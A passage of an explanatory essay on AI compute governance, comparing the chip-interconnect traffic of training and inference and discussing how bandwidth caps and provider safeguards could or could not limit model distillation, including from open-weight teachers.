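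Limits on the connections between chips are simpler and much closer to use. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model work in parallel and constantly exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. Copies that only answer requests have almost nothing to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, with each group of chips sending and receiving a full set every ten seconds, training requires

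2 × 6.71 × 10¹¹ × 2 / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

A group of 72 chips that answers requests handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, it needs only

72 × 10⁴ × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second,

which is nearly 200,000 times less. A cap between the two figures would leave the service running and make large-scale training impractically slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two linked machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at around 700 kilobytes per second. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts were still easy to detect.

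The software takes an engineer a couple of weeks to install and reveals the amount of traffic but not its content. The prototype relies on the owner to report honestly, so it would need more secure hardware before rival states could depend on it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that the limits may not stop fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the parameters, or RL, which consists largely of running the model.

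For narrow distillation, the bigger problem is that training can be small enough to fit inside one group of chips, while the limits apply only between groups. A group that serves a large model may contain dozens of chips, and *s1* trained its 32B student on 16 chips in 26 minutes. The measurements also can't distinguish one model answering requests from another, so they wouldn't reveal which teacher was running.

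### Teachers that no provider can watch

None of a provider's measures work on an open-weight teacher running on private chips. The developer running it can read all of its reasoning, and nobody else can block or alter its answers. Safeguards would have to be built into the model before its release, as when O'Brien and colleagues removed biological material from the pretraining data. Treaty inspectors could check declared data centres, but a teacher that runs on eight chips can be used elsewhere.

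According to 许, Anthropic warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences. Distillers can already use open-weight models instead, so protecting a closed model keeps a skill scarce only until an open-weight model has it too, which in 2026 has usually taken only months.
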